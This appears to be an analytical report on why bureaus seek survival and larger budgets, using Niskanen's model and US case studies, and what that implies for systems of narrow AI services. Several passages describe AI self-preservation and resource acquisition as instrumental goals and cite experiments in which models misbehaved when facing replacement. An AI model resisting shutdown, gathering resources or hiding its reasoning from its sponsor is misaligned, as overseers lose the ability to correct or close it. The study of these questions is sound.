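# Self-preservation and budget growth in organizations whose members do narrow jobs: what it implies for systems of AI services

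## The question, the terms and five possible explanations

Organizations often try to survive and grow. Government bureaus ask for larger budgets, charities look for a new cause when the old one is settled, and public offices resist closure. Yet most of the people in them do narrow jobs that have little to do with the organization's future. The most familiar explanation starts from what those people stand to lose. The subject also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because one proposal for very capable AI relies on many systems that each do a limited task, as an office relies on its clerks.

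The Legal Services Corporation, which funds local legal aid programs for poor people in the United States, is one example. A lawyer in one of those programs works on evictions or benefit claims, one client at a time. In the spring of 1980, Congress was considering whether to renew the Corporation's legal authority and how much to give it for 1981. The Corporation had requested $353 million, and the White House supported $321 million. Some members of the House Budget Committee proposed ending the program. Their proposal got no serious debate, but a cut to $278 million failed by only 14 votes to 11.

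The Corporation responded with a campaign, which the Comptroller General of the United States (1981), the head of Congress's audit office, described in a legal decision. About once a month, the Corporation and a national organization of local programs sent coordinators in the states packets of fact sheets, examples of favorable editorials and bar association letters, and instructions for visiting members of Congress. The visitors were to report back on each member's attitude. The Comptroller General concluded that the Corporation could lawfully put its views to Congress but had broken the law by soliciting support among the public. GAO's *Legal Services Corporation* (1984), later testimony from the same audit office, called such work "survival-related activities".

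The campaign consisted of narrow jobs. Coordinators relayed messages between Washington and their states, and local staff asked bar leaders for letters. It is unclear what produced the campaign as a whole. The staff had salaries at risk, but they also had clients who would lose their lawyers, and the memoranda fit either motive. The question is whether the packets would still have gone out if software with no salary had done every one of those jobs.

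The answer matters for comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model that the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). In this model, general capability comes from many AI services rather than one unified agent. Each service performs a defined task on request, such as translating a document or developing a new service. Much of the model's promise for safety depends on these tasks being limited. A human bureau is perhaps the closest existing example of such a system, since its staff are bounded members, meaning people or AI systems whose task is limited in scope and duration. If organizations of bounded members tend to resist closure whatever the members personally have at stake, the proposal has a problem. But if the resistance comes from salaries and careers, the human record is weak evidence about AI services,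 which have neither.

### Instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an older argument, about a single machine, that an AI system would protect itself even without a salary to defend. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized it with the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk from 2008, applied the same reasoning to resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so a capable system will try to get more of them.

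In this report, survival and resources are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any further aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, as long as their final goals extend some way into the future. He kept this condition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the "final goals concern the future".

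A simple inequality shows how much work the condition does. Let p be the probability that the system's goal is achieved if the system keeps running, q the probability if someone switches it off, and c the cost of staying on, measured as a share of what achieving the goal is worth. The system has an instrumental reason to stay on when

p − q > c

For the chess robot, q is zero because only its own games count, and p stays high as long as there are games to play. For a service that translates one sentence, the gap between p and q lasts only until the sentence is finished, after which the service has no reason to survive.

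A limited goal does not always close the gap between p and q. In Bostrom's example, an agent told to make 32 paperclips can keep checking that there are really 32, and each check raises p by a tiny amount. If c is zero, the agent never has a reason to stop, and it may go on acquiring resources for more checks. A safe bound therefore has to cover time and expense as well as the number of paperclips. However, if a successor will carry on the work just as well, q rises to equal p, and even an agent with an endless goal has no instrumental reason to prefer its own survival.

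Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word's suggestion of an inner urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, yet no one says they have a tax-filing drive. For organizations, a drive is best understood as a persistent tendency of the whole system to preserve itself or gain resources, whatever the cause. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply most directly to an agent with one set of goals, and an office may not be such an agent. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro remarked that when an agent is made of many components, conflict between locally rational parts often makes the whole irrational.

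### Principals and agents

Economists look at the same office from the point of view of whoever pays for it. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who knows or does things that the principal cannot see. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the resulting problems into two types. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. For example, a patient cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge to judge it. Arrow's example is a production unit in a planned economy that conceals how much it could produce in order to get an easier target.

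Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give a small example of hidden action. A mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner does not work hard, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner offers a bonus of $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, hard work raises the miner's expected bonus from about $33 to about $67. In this example that is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The owner still cannot see the effort, but the bonus has brought the miner's aim closer to the owner's.

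Congress was in the owner's position toward the Legal Services Corporation. As the sponsor, the body that funds an organization and can close it, Congress needed to know how much the public valued legal aid. The Corporation's instructions advised that in most cases supporters in the bar and other groups, not legal services staff, should contact members of Congress. A member who received a bar association's letter could not easily tell whether anyone had prompted it. Congress also had little remedy afterwards. In *Misuse of Appropriated Funds by the Legal Services Corporation* (1981), GAO, the audit office, doubted that the government could recover the money from local programs, because the Corporation's own rules had authorized the spending.

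Differing aims and hidden knowledge usually appear together, but replacing people with software might remove only one of them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that competing incentives are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because a principal with the same information as the agent can in theory write a contract that brings the agent into line. Rauba and colleagues seem to disagree that competing incentives are unnecessary, since they regard unequal information as harmless while agents share the principal's aims and report truthfully. They expect the information gap to remain when AI replaces human staff, because an AI agent works from its own limited window of text, its internal computation is hard to read, and its explanation for a decision may not match the reasoning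 behind it. If they are right, the main questions are whether AI services would have aims that differ from the sponsor's and where such aims would come from.

### Persisting, acting to persist and aiming to persist

The phrase "the agency wants to survive" can describe three different situations. An organization persists if it still exists later, which may take no effort. An advisory committee, for example, can last for decades because no one gets round to abolishing it.

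An organization acts to persist if something in it makes closure less likely. In an automated office, for example, one program might renew the server contract every January because renewal is on its task list. The program helps keep the office going, and it can do so without representing the office or its closure.

Aiming to persist requires more, because some part of the organization must represent its continued existence as a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The April 1980 letter to local directors from the heads of the Corporation and its partner organization meets this standard. It named the threats to the budget, asked for help against those threats and gave the vote counts. The aim belonged to particular officers, though, and we need not suppose that the Corporation had a mind besides theirs. Aiming to persist also doesn't guarantee success. Legal Aid History's *1981-1996* recounts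 how the Corporation later had to eliminate its research institute and shrink its regional offices.

A rough way to tell whether something aims at a result or merely acts in a way that produces it is to block its usual route. If the web page for the server contract moves, the renewal program fails and the office goes offline, whereas an official who finds one committee hostile will try another. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) makes a related distinction for AI systems, between tendencies that follow from the end designers impose on a system and behavior that only resembles the pursuit of a goal, which can arise when training, user inputs and infrastructure happen to interact. Either could make a system hard to shut down, but deleting an item from a task list is much easier than stopping something that looks for another way.

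### Five explanations and what each predicts for AI services

According to the *self-interest explanation*, an organization seeks survival and money because its members gain pay, security, status or power from them. Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureau is a well-known formal version. The rewards need not be financial. Arrow noted that economic models were only beginning to include dismissal and still left out most social rewards, and Bostrom attributes a great deal of human accumulation to the pursuit of status, friends and influence. If this explanation is right and AI services with no career, pay or fear of dismissal fill every post, the lobbying should stop and requests for money should follow the workload. Every post has to be filled this way because a human director would still have a career, and so would the managers of a company that sells the services.

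Legal aid lawyers could also have fought the cuts for unselfish reasons. Poor people will keep needing lawyers, so an organization charged with meeting that need can use another year's budget. This is the *assigned-goal explanation*, in which the organization seeks survival and money because they help with the open-ended task it was given. It applies Bostrom's argument to an office, and it predicts that the behavior would continue without the human staff, provided that something in the system, perhaps a planning service, keeps track of the open-ended task and reasons about it. If every service has information only about its own job and stops when that job is done, no part of the system can work out that closure would be a setback.

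Offering the office a better successor would help distinguish these two accounts. An office that cares only about its task should hand over its files, since q is now as high as p, but employees who would lose their jobs in the handover have good reason to object.

The *selection explanation* requires no motive. Organizations that happen to protect themselves last longer, so they are the ones we observe. Changing the staff makes no immediate difference to this process. If a thousand automated offices differ in small ways, and those with automatic contract renewal close less often, then after some years most of the surviving offices will have automatic renewal, though no one in them sought it. How strongly selection favors self-protection depends on what the sponsor rewards. Drexler observes that software best avoids being scrapped by providing valuable services, and where that holds, selection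 favors usefulness. Where sponsors cannot judge usefulness, selection may favor whatever makes an office awkward to close. For a trait to spread beyond the survivors, new offices would also have to copy the old ones.

Sometimes the resistance to closing an organization comes from outside it. The National Technical Information Service, an office of the US Commerce Department, sells copies of technical reports. When the department moved to close it in 1999, the congressman whose district included its headquarters promised to oppose the plan, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. A column in Route Fifty (2000) credited the agency's long life to a small constituency that could keep raising objections until reformers lost interest. In 2014 senators were sponsoring another bill to abolish it, according to Government Executive's *Why Is This Commerce Department Agency Charging Other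 Agencies for Free Reports?* (2014). The *dependence explanation* is that an organization or system persists because outsiders rely on it and either defend it or cannot replace it. AI services would have this protection in full, even if they did nothing to earn it. Persistence should then depend on how many people rely on the system and how easily they could switch, not on anything the services do when threatened with closure. The agency's director did defend it at a hearing in 2014, so even in this case outside support was not its only defense.

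The *imitation explanation* applies only to AI. Models may protect themselves or others because they learned such behavior from human writing or from training. Bostrom raised an early form of the idea in 2012, when he suggested that digital copies of human brains might inherit the motives of the originals. Language models instead learn from text by people who mostly do not want to die or be fired. On this account, self-protection could appear in a service that gains nothing by it, even one whose task is already finished. It should also change with the training material, and perhaps with how closely the situation resembles a familiar story. Rauba and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which AI models in simulated settings misbehaved when they learned that they were about to be replaced. Those results show that a model can react badly to replacement without having a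 career to protect, but they do not establish imitation as the reason, because a model that reasons from an assigned goal could do the same.

Several of these explanations can be true of one organization, and in the Legal Services case at least three probably were. The Corporation encouraged several groups to support it, including an organization of legal aid employees, who had jobs to protect. The April letter cited the interests of clients, which the Corporation was assigned to serve. Clients' councils spoke for people who depended on the service. Testing the selection explanation requires a comparison with programs that closed, so one case is not enough.

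The explanations also reinforce one another, so we can't assume that removing the staff's self-interest would leave the others unchanged. Legal aid had real outside support, but the Corporation spent a year organizing it. If AI services filled every post, clients would need lawyers as much as before, but perhaps no one would tell them when the budget committee was due to vote.

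## Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureau

The economist William Niskanen developed a mathematical version of the self-interest explanation between 1968 and 1975. Earlier writers had already described officials as self-interested. In 1955 the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued, half in jest, that officials multiply whether or not there is more work, because they want subordinates rather than rivals and make work for one another. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) described officials as people who want promotion and tell their superiors whatever will help their careers. Two years later Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* sorted officials by what they want. The "climbers" among them see a larger budget as good for their careers, and Downs expected them to dominate a bureau in its early years, as Conybeare notes in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*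 (1984). Niskanen added a prediction of how much a bureau would produce and how much money it would get.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Economists at the time usually assumed that governments and their officers acted selflessly to correct market failures, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an obituary by Weimer, a former student. Niskanen, who had worked as an analyst at the RAND Corporation and the Defense Department, assumed instead that officials act in their own interest.

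The model first appeared in Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and then in a 1971 book. Suppose a bureau is the sole inspector of bridges, and a single sponsor pays for all of its work. The sponsor knows what any number of inspections is worth to it, but only the head of the bureau knows what they cost. The two bargain over a year's budget for a year's work, not a price per inspection. The head gains from a larger budget.

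The lump-sum bargain gives the head a great deal of power, an insight Niskanen credited to Tullock. A shopper who finds apples expensive can buy fewer, but the sponsor must take the whole package or go without. It should therefore accept any package worth at least its price, which lets the head ask for a budget close to the full value of the inspections.

Niskanen argued that the head of a bureau wants a larger budget because salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and the ease of running and changing the bureau all rise with the total budget. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy later objected that senior officials would rather reshape their bureau's work than enlarge it.

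### How much the bureau produces

Let Q be the number of inspections. In the notation of Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the sponsor values them at

B = aQ − bQ²

and the least they can cost is

C = cQ + dQ²

with all four constants positive. The first inspection is worth about a and costs about c. Each further one is worth a little less, since the most dangerous bridges come first, and costs a little more. Because the head can ask for the full value, B is also the largest budget the bureau can get for Q inspections.

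The surplus, meaning what society gains from the work, is value minus cost:

B − C = (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q²

One more inspection adds about a − 2bQ in value and c + 2dQ in cost. The surplus is largest where these are equal, which gives the efficient output:

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The head, however, tries to maximize the budget rather than the surplus. The budget rises with output until another inspection is worth nothing to the sponsor, at Q = a/2b. The only other limit is that the budget must cover the cost. Setting B equal to C and dividing by Q gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d), which is twice the efficient output. The bureau produces the smaller of these two amounts.

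Take a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1. The efficient output is 60/4 = 15 inspections, which are worth 1,275 and cost 825, for a surplus of 450. The budget would peak at 50 inspections, but the bureau can't cover its costs beyond 60/2 = 30, so it produces 30. These are worth 2,100 and cost 2,100, leaving no surplus. The last inspection cost about 100 and was worth about 40, but an auditor would find no waste, because every inspection was done as cheaply as possible.

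If inspections are cheaper, with c = 10 and d = 0.25, the efficient output is 90/2.5 = 36. The bureau could cover its costs up to 72 inspections, but the budget peaks at 50, so the head stops there. The budget is 2,500 and the work costs 1,125. Niskanen called the remaining 1,375 "fat". An analyst looking for it should expect no help from the bureau, since the head has no incentive to find out or reveal the lowest possible cost.

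Economists disagree about the benchmark. If costs rise because later inspections take more labor, the benchmark for the first example is 15. If they rise because the bureau bids up the wages of a few qualified engineers, part of the extra cost is income for the engineers and no loss to society, so the benchmark is the output of a competitive industry, which would be 20. Conybeare faults Miller and Moe for getting that competitive supply curve wrong. The bureau produces too much by either standard, with output twice the first benchmark and one and a half times the second.

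Niskanen also concluded that if the users of a service gain nothing from it overall, they have no reason to fight for the bureau's survival, so its defenders should be its own people and the suppliers who profit from its spending. That fits the self-interest explanation and leaves little room for the dependence explanation. But the conclusion follows from treating the sponsor as a single buyer. Legal aid clients, who spoke up for the Legal Services Corporation in 1980, can gain a great deal from a program even if the legislature as a whole values it at no more than its cost.

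### The discretionary budget

In the case Niskanen considered most common, where costs limit output, bureaus in the model do too much but at the lowest possible cost. Weimer remembers that this troubled Niskanen in the seminars that followed the book. In 1974 two economists in Quebec, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, offered a remedy when they argued that officials also want money left over after the work is done.

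Friedman makes the same point in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* with two imaginary officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and no duties at all. Anyone who wants an easy life or a large staff would rather be Bernie.

Bernie cares about the discretionary budget, which is the budget minus the minimum cost of the promised output. Other writers call it slack. The owner of a firm can take profit as income, but civil service rules stop officials from doing the same with slack, so they take it as perquisites, including not having to keep everyone fully busy. They also have a reason to hide it, because a sponsor that discovered the true cost could cut the next budget.

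In a take-it-or-leave-it bargain, the discretionary budget equals the surplus, B − C, so a head who cares only about slack chooses the efficient output. In the first example, the head offers 15 inspections for 1,275, spends 825 on the work and keeps 450 to use at will. In the second, the head offers 36 inspections for 2,304 and keeps 1,620. The sponsor is no better off, since it still pays everything the work is worth. But the bureau now does the right amount of work at an inflated price, which is almost the reverse of Niskanen's original complaint.

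In his 1975 revision, Niskanen assumed that the head's income and perquisites depend on both output and the discretionary budget. Such a head would end up between the two extremes, which in the first example might mean 20 inspections with a budget of 1,600 and slack of 400.

Whether real bureaus come closer to maximizing their budgets or their slack may change over time. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, argues that growing national income favors slack. Slack is a small part of a budget, so a sponsor can more easily tolerate 10 percent more slack than a 10 percent larger budget. By this reasoning, most US federal bureaus should by now be close to maximizing slack. Cullis and Jones had earlier assumed that bureau heads maximize budgets, and predicted that slack would shrink as public services became relatively more expensive. The predictions differ largely because the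 two analyses make different assumptions about what officials want, so more modeling won't settle the disagreement.

### Sponsors who set the terms

Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's assumption that the head of a bureau maximizes its budget, but changed how the model treats the legislature that funds it. They found it odd that Niskanen's legislature told the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and then let the bureau choose. Real legislatures make the final decision, and their committees can ask for more than one option.

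In one version of the model, the legislative committee pays a flat price p for each inspection and decides how many to buy. The result depends on what the bureau's head knows about the committee's wishes when reporting costs.

Suppose first that the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price. It will buy until one more inspection is worth only p, so p = a − 2bQ, and the budget is

pQ = aQ − 2bQ²

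This budget peaks at Q = a/4b, half the output at which the lump-sum budget peaked. The price must also cover the average cost, c + dQ, which limits output to (a − c)/(2b + d). In the first example the cost limit binds, and the committee buys 20 inspections at 60 each. It pays 1,200 for work worth 1,600, so it now gets a net benefit of 400. In the second example the head does best by claiming that each inspection costs 50, when the true average is about 16. The committee then buys only 25, fewer than the efficient 36, so a budget-maximizing head can leave the public with too little of a service.

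If the committee does not reveal its wishes, the head must first state how many inspections the bureau would supply at each possible price. At any given price, more inspections mean a larger budget, so the head's best answer is the largest number whose average cost the price will cover. The committee learns the true average cost from that answer. It can then choose the output that is best for it, which is the efficient one, and pay no more than the cost.

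In the table, the first example's figure comes before the slash and the second's after it. The sponsor's gain is the value of the work minus the budget.

| What the head maximizes and how the sponsor buys | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, lump-sum offer | 30 / 50 | 2,100 / 2,500 | 2,100 / 1,125 | 0 / 0 |
| Slack, lump-sum offer | 15 / 36 | 1,275 / 2,304 | 825 / 684 | 0 / 0 |
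| Budget, unit price, wishes revealed | 20 / 25 | 1,200 / 1,250 | 1,200 / 406 | 400 / 625 |
| Budget, unit price, wishes concealed | 15 / 36 | 825 / 684 | 825 / 684 | 450 / 1,620 |
| Slack, unit price, wishes concealed | 10 / 30 | 600 / 750 | 500 / 525 | 300 / 1,350 |

The last two rows show that when the committee conceals its wishes, it does better with a head who wants the largest possible budget than with one who wants slack. Like a private contractor, the slack-seeking head holds back output to keep a margin on each inspection. Miller and Moe concluded that handing a bureau's work to a monopoly contractor, a reform that Niskanen's followers favored, could leave the public worse off.

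Miller and Moe's result depends on committees that share the legislature's preferences. If the legislators who most want inspections control the committee, and it puts a single proposal to a yes-or-no vote, the bureau can again become oversized, as in Niskanen's model, even with a flat price. If most other legislators hardly care about bridges, the vote may fail unless the program is very small. Miller and Moe therefore attribute oversized government mostly to how legislatures organize themselves. It is also hard for a committee to keep hiding what it wants, because the bureau head learns something from each year's decision, and a member who wants more inspections can leak the rest.

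A sponsor can also check the bureau's figures. Gill's (1995) survey, *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, describes a 1985 model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which the bureau's head can lie about costs but may get caught. The head weighs the larger budget against the chance of detection and a penalty, which the model specifies only as painful and not taken from the budget. Cautious heads lie less, so bureaus no longer always exaggerate their costs. Even without the risk of detection, exaggerating the cost shrinks the budget if a higher price would make the sponsor buy much less.

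### A head with nothing to gain

The single supplier, the sponsor's ignorance of costs and the lump-sum bargain are assumptions about the market in which the bureau works, and they could all hold if a computer program ran it. Only the assumption about what the head wants could involve a personal stake, and Niskanen did not insist on one. In 1968 he wrote that budget maximization should also describe fairly well officials who care little about money and a great deal about changing things in the public interest. He noted that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. Weimer reports that in 1991 Niskanen recognized that some officials are zealots for their bureau's output.

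Suppose, then, that the head has no salary or reputation to protect and has one instruction, to inspect as many bridges as possible with whatever budget the sponsor will grant. The head's problem is to maximize Q, subject to

aQ − bQ² ≥ cQ + dQ²

Dividing by Q gives Q ≤ (a − c)/(b + d), so the head chooses Q = (a − c)/(b + d), the same output as Niskanen's selfish head when costs set the limit. In the first example, the unselfish head also produces 30 inspections, asks for 2,100 and uses up the whole surplus. The two heads choose the same output because each extra inspection up to that point increases the budget. Wyckoff therefore treats budget-maximizing and output-maximizing bureaus as one type.

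The unselfish head also has a reason to keep costs secret. A sponsor that knew 15 inspections cost only 825 could refuse the larger package and insist on those 15, which would mean fewer inspections.

In the second example, the two heads choose different numbers of inspections. The selfish head stops at 50, where the budget peaks. The head told to do as much as possible continues to 72, although each inspection after the fiftieth makes the sponsor worse off, perhaps by closing roads for no good reason. The budget falls to 2,016, and the bureau spends all of it on inspections. A head told to stop once further inspections are useless would stop at 50 and need only 1,125. That head would have no use for the other 1,375 that the selfish head would collect, unless it may save the money for next year's bridges. Money then becomes an instrumental goal, and the assigned-goal explanation predicts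 that an unselfish head would ask for it.

Overproduction is therefore weak evidence that officials are selfish, since an open-ended task can lead unselfish officials to overproduce just as readily. Slack spent on comfortable offices is much better evidence, while a reserve fund is consistent with either motive. This makes tests on real bureaus, whose results Weimer calls mixed, harder to interpret, because a bureau may seek a larger budget whether its head wants status or wants more bridges inspected.

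It also affects which remedies would work on AI services. Niskanen proposed, among other remedies, lowering the salaries of a bureau's top 5 percent when its budget rose for a given output. Neither this nor the personal penalties in the model of Bendor and colleagues would affect a head without a salary. Getting caught would deter such a head only if it led to fewer inspections. Paying a flat price and concealing the sponsor's wishes would still work, because a head who wants as much output as possible also offers everything a given price will cover. A simpler remedy is to instruct the service to inspect the 15 bridges on a list at the lowest cost, which gives it no reason to seek a budget of 2,100.

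The model doesn't show whether a group of members with narrow jobs would come to act like an output maximizer without being told to. Its only decision-maker inside the bureau is the head, whose aim is assumed. The inspectors, clerks and accountants appear only as costs. If a planning service is put in charge of many AI services, is told to produce as much as possible, and can bargain on the same terms as Niskanen's bureau head, the algebra gives good reason to expect budget requests as large as the head's. If no service chooses the total output or prepares the budget request, the model gives no basis for a prediction, because it doesn't describe how the separate jobs would combine to produce a request.

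## What tests on real bureaus and officials found

Researchers can test Niskanen's argument in parts. It requires that a bureau can get more money than its sponsor would choose to give, and that its officials want that money. If self-interest is the cause, the officials must also gain personally from the extra money. André Blais and Stéphane Dion's 1991 book *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* summarized the first two decades of tests, which had mixed results. These results are hard to interpret partly because, as Weimer points out, each test has to assume something about how the sponsor oversees the bureau.

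### School budgets in Oregon

In the early 1970s, Oregon's school districts made voters something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. School officials proposed a budget, and local voters accepted or rejected it. Officials could call further votes, up to a legal limit. If voters kept rejecting the budget, the district had to use a fallback budget that depended on rules in the state constitution. In many districts the fallback was too small to run the schools, and some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

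*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) works out what officials should propose in such a vote if they always prefer more spending. Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend $900 per student and minds overspending as much as underspending. That voter will approve up to $1,000 if the fallback is $800, and up to $1,300 if it is $500. Officials should therefore get larger budgets where the fallback is worse for the voter.

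Niskanen's model assumes the extreme case, in which a bureau gets no money if legislators reject its budget request. The political scientist Terry Moe objected that it is more reasonable to assume the bureau keeps last year's budget. On that assumption the bureau has much less power, as Cornejo Rallo (2021) recounts in *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"*, a review of Niskanen's ideas after 50 years.

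Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested the prediction on 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. The first proposals averaged $957 per student. The researchers estimated that schools could not open on a fallback below about $211 per student. After allowing for family income, local taxes and the number of students per family, they estimated that districts with fallbacks just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent.

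Voters' ignorance of state aid had a larger effect than the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, but people voted as if this aid did not exist. Districts could therefore collect the local taxes that voters would have approved without aid and spend the state's money as well, which raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent. Officials could benefit without concealing anything, as long as they did not correct the misunderstanding.

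The officials did not bargain perfectly, since voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected their first proposal. Sixteen of those districts put the same budget to a second vote, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut the request by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that officials may have expected more supporters to turn out once closure became a real possibility. In a Michigan district that another economist studied, an identical budget passed on the second try after more women with school-age children voted.

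Districts with low fallbacks may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, so a change in the rules is a better test. From 1987 through 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district a fallback at least as large as its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

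The Oregon studies are good evidence that officials can get more than voters want when the rules favor them. But the studies assume that officials want more spending and do not examine why. A superintendent who wants smaller classes, one who hopes for a higher salary, and a budgeting program instructed to fund the schools as fully as possible would all have the same reason to exploit a low fallback budget. Oregon's remedy should work on all three, because it changes what happens when voters reject a proposed budget.

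Evidence from other public services is less favorable to Niskanen. In the case he thought most common, where costs limit output, a bureau's total budget should fall when its work becomes more expensive. In the earlier example, if the cost of the first bridge inspection rises from 40 to 44, the bureau cuts inspections from 30 to 28, and its budget falls from 2,100 to 2,016. In economists' terms, demand for public services should look elastic, with output falling by a larger percentage than the average cost rises. The estimates economists had published by 1981 did not support this prediction or a related one about how many people governments employ.

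That failure is stronger evidence against the bureau's supposed bargaining power than against the idea that officials are selfish. An unselfish head who wanted as many inspections as possible would cut output by the same amount, so the prediction is wrong for that head too. Perhaps few sponsors are in as weak a position as an Oregon voter choosing between an inflated budget and a closed school.

### Pay and agency growth

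Niskanen expected salary, among other rewards, to rise with a bureau's budget. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this on a random sample of white-collar US government employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. A simple explanation is that civil service rules largely protect federal employees from changes in their agency's staffing or budget.

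The result is direct evidence about members with narrow jobs, because they make up most of such a sample. A claims examiner whose pay follows a government-wide scale has little financial reason to care whether the agency grows by 2 percent or 10. But the study is weaker evidence about the heads of bureaus, who make the budget requests in Niskanen's model and rarely turn up in a random sample. It also concerns growth rather than survival, and an employee who gains nothing from a larger budget might still fight the agency's closure just to keep a job.

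Employees can also pursue their interests without enlarging their own agency. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, examined what federal employees achieve collectively. Such a group can seek better terms of employment for all its members, regardless of which agencies are growing.

Different pay rules can restore the link between an agency's size and its salaries. Chile's budget law limits how many people an agency may employ and how much it may spend on them, but the head of an agency can move contract staff to a higher pay grade. Cornejo Rallo explains that this is easier in a large agency, because some posts are always empty between a resignation and the next hire, and the unspent salaries cover the raises for a while. Eventually the higher grades push up the budget. In 2020 a new provision required agencies to get the budget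 office's approval for planned hires and promotions.

The head of a Chilean agency may raise employees' pay grades because staff associations press for it, because employees would otherwise leave for better-paid posts, or because the raises seem fair. Employees' interest in their own pay can therefore increase a budget even when the head who requests the money has nothing to gain. Cornejo Rallo concludes that Niskanen's idea is still relevant because Chile's controls seem to assume that officials maximize budgets. But this is only indirect evidence of how officials behave, since it concerns what the government expects of them.

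### How much officials want to spend

Julie Dolan, a political scientist at Macalester College, asked officials directly about their preferences. Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the American public with members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in the federal government. Government Executive (2002) reported that the executives favored more spending than the public did on only two of 15 government programs, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted more spending, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

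If executives want less spending than the public does, that is only weak evidence of restraint. Dolan acknowledged that people "hardly demonstrate fiscal prudence" when a survey asks about particular programs, and that executives know more about what the government already spends. Also, the relevant comparison in Niskanen's model is with the sponsor, here Congress, and an official can want less spending than the public does but more than Congress does.

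The executives' views on their own departments' programs are more informative, because an official who was frugal in general but wanted a bigger department would make an exception for its programs. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and they thought public schools more deserving of an increase. Dolan argued that self-serving budget maximizers would have favored their own programs more strongly. But officials can easily sound public-spirited in a survey, and they may behave differently when their department's budget is under negotiation.

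Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, ran an experiment in 2013 on whether devotion to public service leads people to set larger budgets. Chung, Rhee and Liu describe it in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Approaches on Public Service Motivation*. In the experiment, 140 students in the United States read a short scenario with the previous years' budgets for several programs, including welfare support and social services, and decided how much each should get. They also filled in a questionnaire on public service motivation, which is roughly how strongly they want to serve the public. Students with high scores did not set significantly larger budgets.

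The experiment comes unusually close to removing the personal stake, because the students had no jobs in the agency and nothing to lose if its budget was small. But the test was not strong. The students answered the questionnaire after they had set the budgets, and Chung and colleagues warn that the first task could have influenced the answers. The sample of 140 people was also so small that a simple test would miss a correlation of 0.15 more often than it would find one.

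A general wish to serve the public is also different from commitment to one program. A student who divides money among several good causes has a reason to limit each one's share, while the head of a bridge bureau is responsible only for bridges. Chung and colleagues searched the literature in June 2020 and found 26 experiments on public service motivation, of which only Moynihan's was about budget maximization.

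### The last week of the fiscal year

US officials spend heavily every September, whatever they say in surveys. The fiscal year ends on September 30, and most of the discretionary money that agencies haven't committed by then goes back to the Treasury. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) measured the rush using records of 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The rush was stronger for building repairs, furniture, office equipment and information technology (IT).

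Liebman and Mahoney looked at 686 major IT projects worth $130 billion to find out whether the late purchases were worse. Each project had a rating that combined the judgment of the agency's chief information officer with data on cost and delays. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating compared with other projects. The final version of the study has similar results, and the American Economic Association's summary, *Use it or lose it* (2017), reports odds at least 2.3 times as high.

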